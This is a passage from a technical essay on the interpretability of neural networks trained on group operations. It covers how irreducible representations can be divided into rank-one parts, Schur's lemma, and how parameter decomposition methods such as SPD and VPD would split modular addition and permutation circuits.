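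The encoding also determines the order. The paper encodes each group element by permuting the entries of one fixed vector, of which a one-hot vector is a special case. For products of two elements, the network next learns the irrep with the largest value of

s³ / √(Cd),

where s is the largest singular value of the encoding's coefficient matrix for that irrep, C is 1 for real irreps and 2 for the others, and d is the dimension. In S5, the six-dimensional irrep would come before the sign irrep if its s were more than about 1.35 times as large. With one-hot inputs, s is the same for all irreps, which leaves only the preference for small irreps described earlier. Irreps of equal dimension then tie, and the theorem, which requires distinct values, cannot determine whether the network learns standard or standard ⊗ sign first.

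The proof assumes that neurons stay in their irrep while the loss drops. This was approximately true in the paper's experiments, and closer to true when the starting weights were smaller. The paper also proves that the part of the loss that involves only the products of all the inputs cannot push a neuron out of its irrep. The rest of the loss, which comes from the unwanted terms, still could.

Longer products make a single hidden layer impractical. If the network has to compose k elements and its neurons raise their preactivations to the power k, each product of k matrix entries needs at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons. For real irreps, the construction uses 2ᵏ⁻¹ · Σdᵏ⁺¹ neurons. In S5, this gives 1,190 neurons for products of two permutations and 12,236 for products of three. In 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups, the width networks needed grew with product length roughly as predicted.

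Deeper networks can avoid this growth because the group operation is associative. A recurrent network can take one element at a time and multiply it into the product so far, reusing the same neurons at every step, so its width does not depend on k. A network with several layers can multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel, then pairs of the results, and finish after about log₂ k layers. Both constructions use a separate calculation for each irrep. The paper proves that such weights exist but not that gradient descent finds them. Recurrent networks trained on pairs of numbers with modular addition in each coordinate provide partial evidence. They learned irreps one at a time, and the matrix that carries information from one step to the next became approximately block-diagonal, with separate blocks for different irreps.

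## Dividing one irreducible representation into rank-one parts

Training drives each neuron towards a rank-one piece of a single irrep, but the group determines only the irrep as a whole, not how it divides into pieces. The pieces are parts of the mechanism only if something singles out their directions. Nothing does this in the embeddings of an ideal network, where the singular values within an irrep are all equal, so any perpendicular axes give an equally valid SVD. In the hidden layer, the ReLU singles out directions because it acts on each neuron separately.

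The proof uses Schur's lemma, a standard result of representation theory. The circuit formulas come from *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. The singular values below follow from those formulas, but the paper does not compute them.

### Many divisions of one plane

For one frequency ω of modular addition, let r(s) = (cos ωs, sin ωs) be the point on the circle that represents the number s. If s is the sum of the inputs, the score of a candidate c is 2 r(s)ᵀr(c), which equals 2 r(s)ᵀ I r(c), where I is the identity matrix. Writing I as a sum of rank-one matrices therefore divides the score into one term per matrix.

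If u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, then I = uuᵀ + vvᵀ, whatever the direction of u. The coordinate axes and the diagonals, for example, give

```
[ 1  0 ]     [ 1  0 ]     [ 0  0 ]     [ 0.5  0.5 ]     [  0.5  −0.5 ]
[ 0  1 ]  =  [ 0  0 ]  +  [ 0  1 ]  =  [ 0.5  0.5 ]  +  [ −0.5   0.5 ]
```

Vectors that are not perpendicular can also work. For three unit vectors u at 120° to one another, the matrices uuᵀ add up to 1.5 · I, so I is two thirds of their sum.

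In the earlier example, 3 + 6 = 2 modulo 7, the right answer scores 2 at frequency 1. Three divisions of that score are:

| Directions of the parts | Contributions to the logit of 2 |
|---|---|
| 0° and 90° | 0.10 and 1.90 |
| 45° and 135° | 0.57 and 1.43 |
| 0°, 120° and 240° | 0.07, 1.22 and 0.72 |

Each row adds up to 2 before rounding. The first row contains the cosine and sine components of the output map. The cosine component supplies 5% of the logit, but after a 45° rotation the corresponding part supplies 28%.

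Ablations cannot determine which axes are right. Rotating the axes by ωt has the same effect as adding t to both s and c. So removing one part while leaving the other frequencies intact gives the same accuracy over all inputs for p different positions of the axes, although it reduces performance on different inputs each time.

### Four axes or five vectors

The standard irrep of S5 acts on a four-dimensional space, and any four perpendicular unit vectors in that space divide its identity matrix into four rank-one parts. Choosing these vectors takes six independent angles, compared with one for a pair of perpendicular unit vectors in the plane.

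The five vectors b₁ to b₅ of the ρ-set give another division. Each is the projection of a coordinate vector of five-dimensional space onto the subspace of vectors whose entries sum to zero. The outer products of the coordinate vectors sum to the 5 × 5 identity matrix, so the outer products of their projections sum to the identity matrix of the subspace, and I = Σ bbᵀ. The projections have length √0.8, and if we rescale them to length 1, the formula becomes I = (4/5) Σ bbᵀ. This division has five parts although the rank is four, and the vectors are not perpendicular.

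The advantage of this division over all the perpendicular ones is that S5 only permutes its parts. Suppose S5 also permuted four perpendicular axes, possibly reversing some of them. Because the irrep cannot be broken up, S5 could take any axis to any other, and the permutations that keep one axis in place would form a subgroup of 120/4 = 30 elements. Every group of 30 elements contains an element of order 15, meaning one that first gives the identity after 15 repetitions. No permutation of five objects has an order above 6, so S5 has no such subgroup, and every division into four perpendicular parts breaks the symmetry.

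Up to scale, b₁ to b₅ are also the only five nonzero vectors that S5 permutes. The stabiliser of each vector must have 24 elements, and the only subgroups of S5 of that size are those that fix one place. If such a subgroup fixes a vector, the vector has equal entries in the other four places, so it is a multiple of one of the five. The group therefore determines a set of rank-one matrices in this irrep, but there are five of them, one more than the rank requires.

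By contrast, the standard irrep of S4 has two symmetric divisions. One uses the four corners of a tetrahedron, and the other uses the three lines through the midpoints of its opposite edges. These lines lie along the vectors b₁ + b₂, b₁ + b₃ and b₁ + b₄, which are perpendicular and which every permutation maps to one another or to their negatives. For addition modulo a prime p, the smallest ρ-set has p vectors and can start at any phase, so symmetry under the group does not determine any small set of directions.

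### Why the singular values are equal

Every irrep of a finite group with real matrices has a basis in which these matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they preserve lengths and angles. Let M be a symmetric matrix that commutes with all of them, so that Mρ(g) = ρ(g)M. Then M is a multiple of the identity, for the following reasons:

1. As a symmetric matrix, M has a real eigenvalue λ. Let E be the space of all vectors x with Mx = λx.
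2. If x is in E, then Mρ(g)x = ρ(g)Mx = λρ(g)x, so ρ(g)x is in E too. Every matrix of the irrep therefore maps E into itself.
3. An irrep has no such subspace except zero and the whole space. E contains a nonzero vector, so it is the whole space, and M = λI.

Symmetry matters here. A quarter turn of the plane commutes with all rotations but is not a multiple of the identity. Its singular values are equal all the same, and this holds in general. If any matrix N commutes with an orthogonal irrep, then NᵀN is symmetric and commutes with it as well, so NᵀN = σ²I. If N is not zero, it is σ times an orthogonal matrix Q, and for any perpendicular unit vectors v₁ to v_d,

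N = σ(Qv₁)v₁ᵀ + … + σ(Qv_d)v_dᵀ.

Every such sum is an SVD of N, so the decomposition has no preferred axes.

The lemma also explains the divisions of the identity. The sum of bbᵀ over a ρ-set commutes with the irrep because the group only reorders its terms, so the sum is a multiple of the identity. If the set has n unit vectors, comparing traces gives I = (d/n) Σ bbᵀ. The factor d/n is 3/4 for the tetrahedron and 1/4 for the icosahedron. *Designing Strassen's algorithm* (2017) derives the same property from Schur's lemma for the images of any unit vector under a nontrivial irrep.

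### The left weights of an ideal circuit

In an ideal ρ-set circuit, the neuron for the pair (b, b′) has the left weight bᵀρ(x)a for the input x, and all neurons share the vector a. These weights form a matrix with one row for each neuron and one column for each group element. This matrix is the product of a matrix whose rows are the vectors bᵀ and a matrix whose columns are the vectors ρ(x)a. By the lemma, each factor has d equal singular values, so their product has rank d and d equal singular values.

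For the standard irrep with the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 from the earlier example, the squares of the left weights add up to 24,000, and each of the four singular directions accounts for 6,000. The directions can be chosen freely. If the first one is the direction of b₁, removing it deletes the left weights of the five neurons with b = b₁ and reduces the squared weight of each of the other 20 by 6.25%. If it is the direction of (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), removing it reduces the squared weight of each of ten neurons by 62.5% and leaves the other 15 unchanged. Either direction can come first in a correct SVD of the same matrix.

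A rank of four seems to conflict with the rank of 16 that Chughtai and colleagues give for the standard part of each embedding in their S5 network. When a is fixed, the left weights span only four of the 16 dimensions of this irrep, and so do the right weights. The output weights, −bᵀρ(z)b′, use every combination of b and b′, so they span all 16 dimensions, and by the same argument all 16 singular values are equal.

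The two figures are compatible if 16 is the dimension of the space that contains the embedding weights. The published percentages measure how much of each embedding lies in that space, and 93% could lie there whether the weights filled four dimensions or all 16. Small differences in a between neurons would also make the other twelve singular values slightly larger than zero, raising the exact rank to 16 without changing the calculation much.

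Another possibility is that the vector a varied substantially in that network. The rank is then four times the number of dimensions its values span. In the networks where Wu and colleagues found that a varied, its values lay in a plane, which would give a rank of eight. A substantial rank of 16 requires values that span all four dimensions. Counting the embedding's large singular values would distinguish these cases, since there would be four, eight or 16 of them.

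### How noise chooses the axes

Trained weights never have exactly equal singular values, so a computer that calculates their SVD will return definite axes. Consider two matrices that differ slightly from the identity:

```
[ 1.01   0    ]          [ 1      0.01 ]
[ 0      0.99 ]          [ 0.01   1    ]
```

Both matrices have the singular values 1.01 and 0.99. The SVD of the first uses the coordinate axes and that of the second uses the diagonals, so deviations of 0.01 have turned the axes by 45 degrees. How far noise can turn a singular direction depends on the size of the noise relative to the gap between that singular value and the next. If the gap comes from noise, the axes can end up at any angle. The d-dimensional space they span is much more stable, because a large gap separates its singular values from those outside it.

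Unequal values can also have a systematic cause. If some pairs (b, b′) have no neuron, the sum of bbᵀ over the neurons may no longer be a multiple of the identity. Training again with another random seed and comparing both sets of axes in the coordinates of the irrep is a useful check, because axes that come from noise should not match.

The rank-two coefficient matrices that Wu and colleagues found for complex irreps can similarly be divided in several equally good ways within a single neuron. If the neuron takes the real part of a complex rank-one matrix uv\*, multiplying both u and v by the same complex number of length 1 leaves uv\* unchanged but rotates the real axes.

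### Dividing the matrix product

The products inside the network can be divided as well. Let X = ρ(x), Y = ρ(y) and Z = ρ(z⁻¹). In the matrix account, the score of z is

tr(XYZ) = Σ xᵢⱼ yⱼₖ zₖᵢ,

where i, j and k each run from 1 to d. Mathematicians call this expression the matrix-multiplication tensor. Each of its d³ terms multiplies one number read from X, one from Y and one from Z, and a term of this kind is a rank-one tensor. The three readings can be any linear combinations of the matrix entries, so a rank-one tensor need not involve rank-one matrices.

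For d = 2, the formula has eight terms, but Strassen's algorithm needs only seven. *Designing Strassen's algorithm* derives a version of it from three unit vectors at 120°. If u, v and w run through the six orderings of these vectors, then

```
tr(XYZ)  =  tr X · tr Y · tr Z
            +  8/27 · Σ  uᵀX(v−u) · vᵀY(w−v) · wᵀZ(u−w)
```

The proof expands the brackets. Every mixed term cancels because the three vectors add up to zero. The remaining terms equal tr(XYZ) minus the product of the traces because the vectors' matrices uuᵀ add up to 1.5 · I. For example, when X, Y and Z are all the identity, the first term is 8 and the other six add up to −6, which gives the correct trace of 2.

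The same formula works for the five unit vectors of the standard irrep of S5, with (4/5)³ in place of 8/27. There are 5 · 4 · 3 = 60 ordered choices of three different vectors, so the product takes 61 terms instead of 64. This agrees with the general count of d³ − d + 1 in *Matrix multiplication algorithms from group orbits* (2016), which builds such algorithms from the images of one rank-one matrix under a group. Applying Strassen's algorithm twice takes only 49 terms. The same paper describes these terms using a four-dimensional irrep of the group of pairs of S3 elements, with 36 terms coming from rank-one matrices, twelve from rank-two matrices and one from the identity.

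None of these divisions is unique. For any invertible matrices P, Q and R, replacing X with PXQ⁻¹, Y with QYR⁻¹ and Z with RZP⁻¹ leaves tr(XYZ) unchanged. Making this replacement in any list of products that computes the trace gives another list of the same length, generally with different readings. The triangular formula and Strassen's original equations are related by such a change of basis.

For a rotation plane, three products are enough, because the entries of a rotation matrix repeat:

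cos(α + β − γ) = 4/3 · Σ cos(α + φ) · cos(β + φ) · cos(γ + 2φ),

where φ takes three equally spaced values. The first of the three values can be any angle, which is the freedom that the nine-neuron example showed for squared activations.

The theorem of He and colleagues limits which divisions their networks can use. Their rank-one neurons share vectors between layers, so for a real irrep each neuron supplies a product of the form (vᵀXu)(uᵀYs)(sᵀZv). We can split tr(XYZ) into d³ such products by inserting the identity between neighbouring matrices and writing it as a sum over perpendicular axes. Savings like Strassen's, which would need fewer products, are impossible in this form. For each neuron, let t be the vector of all d³ products of an entry of v, an entry of u and an entry of s. If a weighted sum of the neurons' products equals tr(XYZ) for all matrices, the same weighted sum of the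 matrices ttᵀ equals the d³ × d³ identity. Each ttᵀ has rank one, so the sum needs at least d³ of them.

For the standard irrep of S5, neurons of this form therefore need at least 64 products to compute the exact character. For the ρ-set circuit, 25 neurons are enough because it uses a ReLU and computes a different score.

### The case for neurons as parts

The strongest objection to calling the division arbitrary is that the network applies its ReLUs to each number separately, not to an irrep as a whole, and this fixes a set of axes in the hidden layer. For example, the ReLUs turn the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the plane by 45 degrees, the vector becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLUs leave unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating the hidden layer can therefore change the result. The only invertible changes of coordinates that commute with the ReLUs reorder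 the neurons and multiply them by positive factors.

The singular values are also not equal for a single neuron. For a real irrep, a trained neuron's coefficient matrix has approximately rank one, so its two directions are unique up to scale and sign.

In the standard irrep, the clusters of vectors b that Wu and colleagues found lie at the only five directions that S5 permutes in this way, which an arbitrary choice of axes would not explain.

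This is good reason to think that the hidden layer has preferred parts. The pair (b, b′) is a better unit than the neuron, because several neurons often share one pair, and two half-strength copies of a ReLU neuron together compute the same function as one. The pairs differ only in their labels. Multiplying x and z on the left by a fixed element permutes the vectors b, and multiplying y and z on the right by a fixed element permutes the vectors b′. These relabellings can turn any pair into any other, so a circuit for the standard irrep contains 25 copies of the same test.

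The case is weaker with squared activations. If two neurons have preactivations p and q and the same output weights, their combined contribution depends only on p² + q², which does not change when we rotate the vector (p, q). Also, the theorem by He and colleagues explains why the coefficient matrices have rank one, but not which directions they use.

A part of the hidden layer also need not correspond to a single part of a weight matrix. The left weights of the standard circuit can be written as a sum of 25 rank-one matrices, one for each neuron. Neurons with the same b have the same left weights, so grouping them reduces the sum to five matrices, and an SVD reduces it to four. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that constraining parts to rank one does not guarantee that they are simple, because independent mechanisms used on different data can add up to a rank-one matrix.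 In this circuit, five separate tests share one rank-one part of the left weights.

Algorithms that divide weights into rank-one pieces therefore need a rule for combining the pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) proposes clustering pieces that tend to be active together, and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says that recovering a mechanism that spans several ranks requires such grouping.

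### Which choices are arbitrary

The axes of the embedding in the S5 networks are arbitrary because no nonlinear step follows the embedding. We can multiply the embedding by any invertible matrix and the next matrix by its inverse without changing the preactivations. If the invertible matrix is orthogonal, the sum of the squared weights also stays the same, so weight decay does not favour one set of axes over another.

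In a modular addition circuit, all the phases can shift together by any amount, but shifting one neuron's phase alone breaks the cancellation. Likewise, a ρ-set circuit for the standard irrep cannot replace b₁ to b₅ with five arbitrary vectors, because the change of variables in its proof requires the group to permute the vectors.

The choice of the vector a is partly arbitrary. Replacing a with ρ(h)a, for any element h, gives each extra shuffle g the score that h⁻¹gh had before. The right answer keeps its score and the wrong ones exchange theirs, so the margin and the loss do not change. For the standard irrep, the five numbers a₁ to a₅ can therefore be in any of their 120 orders. The gaps between them are not arbitrary, because the smallest gap determines the margin.

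Once training has settled on a vector a, the circuit's score has preferred axes, but its embeddings do not. The score is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), with the weights arranged in a matrix S. For the character, S is the identity matrix, which has no preferred axes. In the ρ-set circuit, S depends on a and generally does not commute with the irrep, so the lemma does not apply to it.

For the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the singular values of S are 5.24, 1.45, 0.76 and 0.55. They add up to 8, the score of the right answer, and the first axis contributes 65% of it. That axis is almost parallel to a, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. The four axes are unique apart from their signs, and small noise in the weights would hardly move the first one. But a network with the same five values in a different order would generally have different axes and exactly the same loss.

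## Methods that divide a network's weights into components

An SVD uses only the weight matrix, which by itself does not determine any axes within an irrep. Parameter decomposition also uses information about the inputs. It assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms at a time, so it searches for parts of the weights that the network needs on some inputs but not on others. If an irrep circuit has such parts, they could supply the axes that the SVD leaves undetermined.

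### Components of any rank

The first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), dates from 2025. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes it, APD treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and writes this vector as a sum of components. Each component is as large as the network and may have any rank in any layer. Training gives the components three properties:

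1. They add up to the original weights.
2. A few of them are enough on any input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the k largest contributors and trains these to reproduce the output by themselves.
3. Each component is simple. A penalty on the singular values of its matrices favours low rank.

These rules allow components of rank two, so a rotation could be a single component, but they do not favour that result. Suppose a matrix carries the five rotations of the network for addition modulo 113, all of which the network needs on every input. The matrix could be divided into one component of rank ten, five of rank two or ten of rank one. The total rank is ten in each case, so the penalty on total rank is the same. The choice among them depends on k, which the user has to set in advance.

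*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that, even on small test networks, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) recovered the known mechanisms only for a very narrow range of settings. APD also needs a lot of memory, since each component has as many parameters as the whole network.

### Rank-one subcomponents and random removal

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) divides each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents, whose number can exceed the matrix's rank. A small auxiliary network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance for each input, as a number between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means that removing any fraction of the subcomponent leaves the output unchanged, even if any amount of the other subcomponents with importance 0 is also removed. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent must be kept in full.

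The method trains the subcomponents and the importance estimates together:

```
W  ≈  Σ u_c v_cᵀ
share of c that stays  =  g_c + (1 − g_c) · r_c       (r_c random, from 0 to 1)

loss  =       squared difference between W and Σ u_c v_cᵀ
        + β₁ · change in the output after removals in all layers
        + β₂ · change in the output after removals in one layer
        + β₃ · Σ g_c^q                                 (q a positive constant)
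```

The last term pushes every importance towards 0, and the two before it counteract this whenever a removal damages the output. Random removal matters because two subcomponents might cancel each other, in which case removing both would do no harm but removing only one would.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tested SPD on networks whose mechanisms were known. One network compresses five features, few of which are active at a time, into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its first matrix has rank two, but SPD divided it into five subcomponents, one for each feature, so an input with one active feature needs only one subcomponent. A second version has a 2 × 2 identity matrix in the middle. SPD divided this matrix into two subcomponents that add up to the identity and left the other 18 available subcomponents near zero.

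Another test network has an output matrix of rank 50, which SPD split into 50 subcomponents that were all active on every input. The paper treats them as a single component of rank 50 and notes that they need not align with any particular basis. The directions inside an irrep likewise form one unit with no preferred basis. The paper proposes grouping subcomponents by shared activity, but it leaves a general algorithm for later work because the correct groups were obvious in the test networks. When the coefficient β₃ was too large, SPD instead split the rank-50 block into roughly one subcomponent per feature, with importances well below 1, and the output got worse.

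### Removal chosen by an adversary

The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes mainly from Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* keeps the rank-one subcomponents and causal importances but tests more strictly whether subcomponents can be removed. In addition to random removals, VPD uses gradient ascent to search for the permitted combination of removals that damages the output most.

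Such a search can find weights that are important even when their neuron outputs nothing. For example, suppose that in the permutation circuit's test for object 5 in first place, a neuron receives −2 from the left input and 2 from the right input. The neuron outputs zero, and still does if we remove both contributions. If we remove only the left one, the preactivation becomes 2, the neuron fires, and the correct answer's score falls. The left weights are therefore important on this input.

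VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, to discourage a single rank-one matrix from serving several unrelated purposes. The penalty grows slightly more than proportionally with how often a subcomponent is important. Some subcomponents still seemed to do two different jobs, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative. A third change adds an explicit remainder for any part of a matrix that the subcomponents miss, and training keeps this remainder small.

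Goodfire's researchers applied VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents remained in use, and on average 205 were important at each position in the text. The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 under random removals and to 2.94 with only the important subcomponents in place. The decomposition is robust only to a weak adversary. An adversary with 20 search steps changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83, and one with 160 steps changed it by 25.3. For comparison, setting all the decomposed matrices to zero changes it by about 67.

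The adversary also showed that some explanations that looked complete were not. The model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with probability 0.586, and six subcomponents by themselves raise this to 0.895. When the adversary chose how much of the remaining subcomponents to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a larger set of 150 subcomponents, it stayed at 0.443. The ablations of the modular addition network by Nanda and colleagues resemble the weaker test without the adversary, since they removed everything outside the ten key directions at once and did not look for the most harmful partial removal.

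*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduces an algorithm for grouping subcomponents, based on minimum description length, the principle that the best description is the shortest. If two subcomponents are always important together, a record of what the network used can list them as one entry, which makes it shorter. The researchers rarely used the algorithm because most subcomponents were interpretable without it.

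### What should happen to a rotation

No published work appears to have applied any of these methods to a network trained on modular addition or permutations. In the closest work, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to a small transformer trained to continue repeated patterns and recovered the expected two-step circuit. They also applied it to GPT-2-small, an early language model, and located subcomponents for concepts such as golf and basketball. For networks trained on modular addition or permutations, we can only calculate which division of the weights gives the lowest loss. Training might not reach that division, and real networks tolerate small errors that the following calculations ignore.

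The embedding is the easiest case, and here the losses favour neither frequencies nor single waves. Its input is a one-hot vector, so the number a uses only the column for a. As in the test with five features, the cheapest division has one subcomponent per column, and only one is important at each position. Dividing the same matrix by frequency would make ten subcomponents important every time. SPD should therefore return the lookup table, number by number, with all five frequencies mixed in every entry. (The VPD decomposition of the language model left out the embedding.)

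Later matrices receive points on circles. With a single frequency, a matrix may pass the points r(a) unchanged to neurons with many different phases. These neurons respond to every direction in the plane, so removing the part uvᵀ has no effect only if v is perpendicular to r(a). For an odd modulus p, this is true for at most one input a, since no two points lie opposite each other. The matrix has rank two, so it needs at least two parts, each important on at least p − 1 of the p inputs. A third part would only increase the total number of important parts across the inputs.

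The losses should therefore produce two subcomponents that are both important on all but two inputs. Grouping subcomponents that are active together would join them and recover the plane. The axes remain arbitrary because any two inputs can be the exceptions, so with p = 113 there are 6,328 equally good pairs of axes.

Real networks use several frequencies, which changes the prediction. For addition modulo 7 with all three frequencies, let x(a) be the list of six coordinates for a. The inner product of x(a) with itself is 3, and with any other x(b) it is −0.5. Now divide the 6 × 6 identity matrix into six parts, where part i reads x(i) − x(0) and writes x(i)/3.5, for i from 1 to 6. The inner products show that part i responds only to the numbers i and 0. We can compare this with the division into rotations:

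| Division of the identity | Important parts for inputs 1 to 6 | For input 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part for each number from 1 to 6 | 1 | 6 | 1.71 |
| Two parts for each frequency | varies with the axes | varies with the axes | at least 5.14 |

The penalty on importance is clearly lower for the first division, in which every part mixes all three frequencies. The resulting description omits the rotations, although the network still computes with them.

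With five frequencies modulo 113, the preference is the same but weaker. A theorem of Chebotarev implies that, for a prime modulus, a nonzero sum of m complex waves is zero on at most m − 1 numbers. A direction within one rotation plane combines two such waves, so it is zero on at most one number. A direction that mixes all five planes combines ten waves and can be zero on nine numbers. The average number of important subcomponents is therefore at least 9.9 for the division into rotations and can be as low as 9.2 for a mixed one. In both cases, nearly all ten subcomponents are important on nearly every input, so grouping by shared activity would merge them into one component of rank ten.

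So grouping finds the pair only when the network has a single frequency. With several frequencies, whether a subcomponent is important tells us almost nothing about which frequency it belongs to. How strongly it responds is more informative. The squared cosine and squared sine of one frequency sum to 1, so their correlation over all inputs is −1, whichever perpendicular axes we choose in the plane, while squares from two different frequencies have a correlation of 0. A grouping rule that used these correlations could recover the pairs if no subcomponent mixed frequencies. If some did, the rule would first have to search the ten-dimensional space for axes that separate the planes.

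The axes may not be arbitrary in the attention heads. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, a head's attention to *a* depends on a single wave with a definite phase, so the head needs only one direction in the plane to compute it. A decomposition of the head's matrices could find that direction, because the other direction has no effect on the head's attention.

### What should happen to the permutation tests

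In the ideal circuit for the standard irrep of S5, the best candidates for parts are the 25 tests, each with its own neuron. In the matrix that feeds the two embeddings into these neurons, a subcomponent that holds all the input weights of one neuron is unimportant whenever that neuron is inactive, because shrinking a negative preactivation cannot make it positive. Each neuron's preactivation takes the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and is positive on 40% of the inputs, so on average ten of the 25 subcomponents are important.

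But the weights for each input have rank four, so eight subcomponents are enough for the whole matrix, even if all of them are always important. The penalty on importance is lower for these eight than for the 25 tests. In large batches, VPD's penalty on frequent use narrows the gap but doesn't close it. For 1,000 input pairs, its value (up to a common factor) is about 87 for the 25 tests and at most 80 for the eight subcomponents. If the circuit's neurons were silent more often, for example because each test fired on only a fifth of the inputs, the 25 tests would have the lower penalty.

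These predictions agree with the purpose of the methods, which is to find parts that a network uses on some inputs but not others. A network trained on group operations uses all of its learned irreps on every input. Its selectivity comes from the input numbers and the ReLUs. In a language model, by contrast, a mechanism for closing brackets is irrelevant to most sentences.

### Whether components have to add up

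APD, SPD and VPD all require the components to sum to the original weights, though sensible components arguably need not do so. Suppose a network represents three features as unit vectors at 0°, 120° and 240° in a plane, and a matrix multiplies every vector by 5. It seems natural to describe the matrix as three mechanisms, each of which reads one feature and writes it back five times as strong. But these three rank-one matrices add up to one that multiplies every vector by 7.5, because each also responds to the other two features.

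Scaling all three parts by two thirds corrects their sum, but then no part alone produces the full response to its own feature. When the first feature is active, its part supplies 3.33 of the required 5, and the other two supply the remaining 1.67. The five vectors of the ρ-set in the standard irrep have a milder form of the same problem. If they divide the identity matrix into five parts, each part supplies 80% of the response to its own vector.

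The reply to this objection is that the matrix is one mechanism of rank two. The three vectors sum to zero, so any matrix that maps two of them to zero also maps the third to zero, and no change to the weights could switch off one feature's response while keeping the other two. Describing the matrix as separate responses also takes more information than listing its four entries, and each further direction adds to the excess. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* adds that the sum requirement prevents feature splitting, in which a method divides a linear map into ever finer pieces as more pieces become available. The method's two subcomponents for the 2 × 2 identity matrix support this.

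I find the reply convincing for a single matrix, but less so for a layer of neurons. Although the weights add up exactly, their effects do not, because a ReLU acts on a sum, and removing one contribution changes how large the others must be for the neuron to fire. This applies to every neuron in the group networks, since each adds a contribution from the left input to one from the right.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose gradients instead of weights. Each gradient measures how the difference between the network's outputs on two inputs changes with each weight. They then look for a set of directions in weight space such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct any one gradient. The directions may have a rank above one, and moving the weights along one of them should mainly change the outputs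 on inputs for which the network uses that direction.

On the network with five features in two dimensions, this method recovered the five expected directions with a reconstruction error of 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues relate to interference between features. But the argument against splitting a plane into more and more directions depends on the sum requirement, which this method lacks. This matters for a rotation because its inputs are spread evenly around a circle.

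### Approaches that keep the block whole

The Wedderburn–Artin theorem shows that a semisimple algebra splits into blocks, much as a representation splits into irreps. If the algebra of a task is known, researchers can test directly whether a network computes with each block independently. *From Groups to Rings* does this for transformers trained on finite algebras, which have addition as well as multiplication. The paper uses interchange interventions, which replace the part of the activations that belongs to one block with its value from another input. If the blocks are independent, only that block of the answer should change.

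Across 11 commutative algebras, the answers changed as predicted at least 97% of the time in every grokked network. Six of these algebras have a part that the theorem does not split into such blocks. When the networks made mistakes, the errors also stayed within one block 3.8 times as often as expected by chance. The intervention gives stronger evidence than an ablation that the block is a unit, because it has to produce a specific new answer. However, it does not search for the blocks, and the quoted results are for commutative algebras, where dividing a larger matrix block does not pose the same problem as it does for S5.

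In some networks, the blocks must appear because of symmetry. Levine summarises a theorem by Marchetti and colleagues about networks that take a function on a group as input and give the same output when the group shifts that function. The theorem assumes that the function the network computes determines each neuron's weights up to a unitary change of basis, the complex counterpart of a change from one set of perpendicular axes to another. Under this assumption, each neuron's weights form an irrep, up to a fixed linear map. For groups in which the order of multiplication matters, these weights are matrices, so a single neuron holds the whole block. If the weights are also orthonormal, they form the group's complete Fourier transform, and one can read the group's multiplication table from them.

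This same freedom to change basis prevents an SVD from determining unique axes, but it does no harm here because the matrix does not need to be divided. The networks for modular addition and permutations, by contrast, spread each block over many neurons.

A rotation plane is the smallest block that real weights allow for most frequencies, but even it has more than one natural division. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) treats modular addition as a three-way table, with a 1 wherever c = a + b, and writes each such block as four mutually orthogonal rank-one terms. These terms correspond to the four products in the expansion of cos(α + β − γ), such as cos α · cos β · cos γ. The earlier formula with three equally spaced phases needs only three products, but they are not orthogonal. Which division a method chooses would therefore depend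 on whether it minimizes the number of terms or requires them to be orthogonal.
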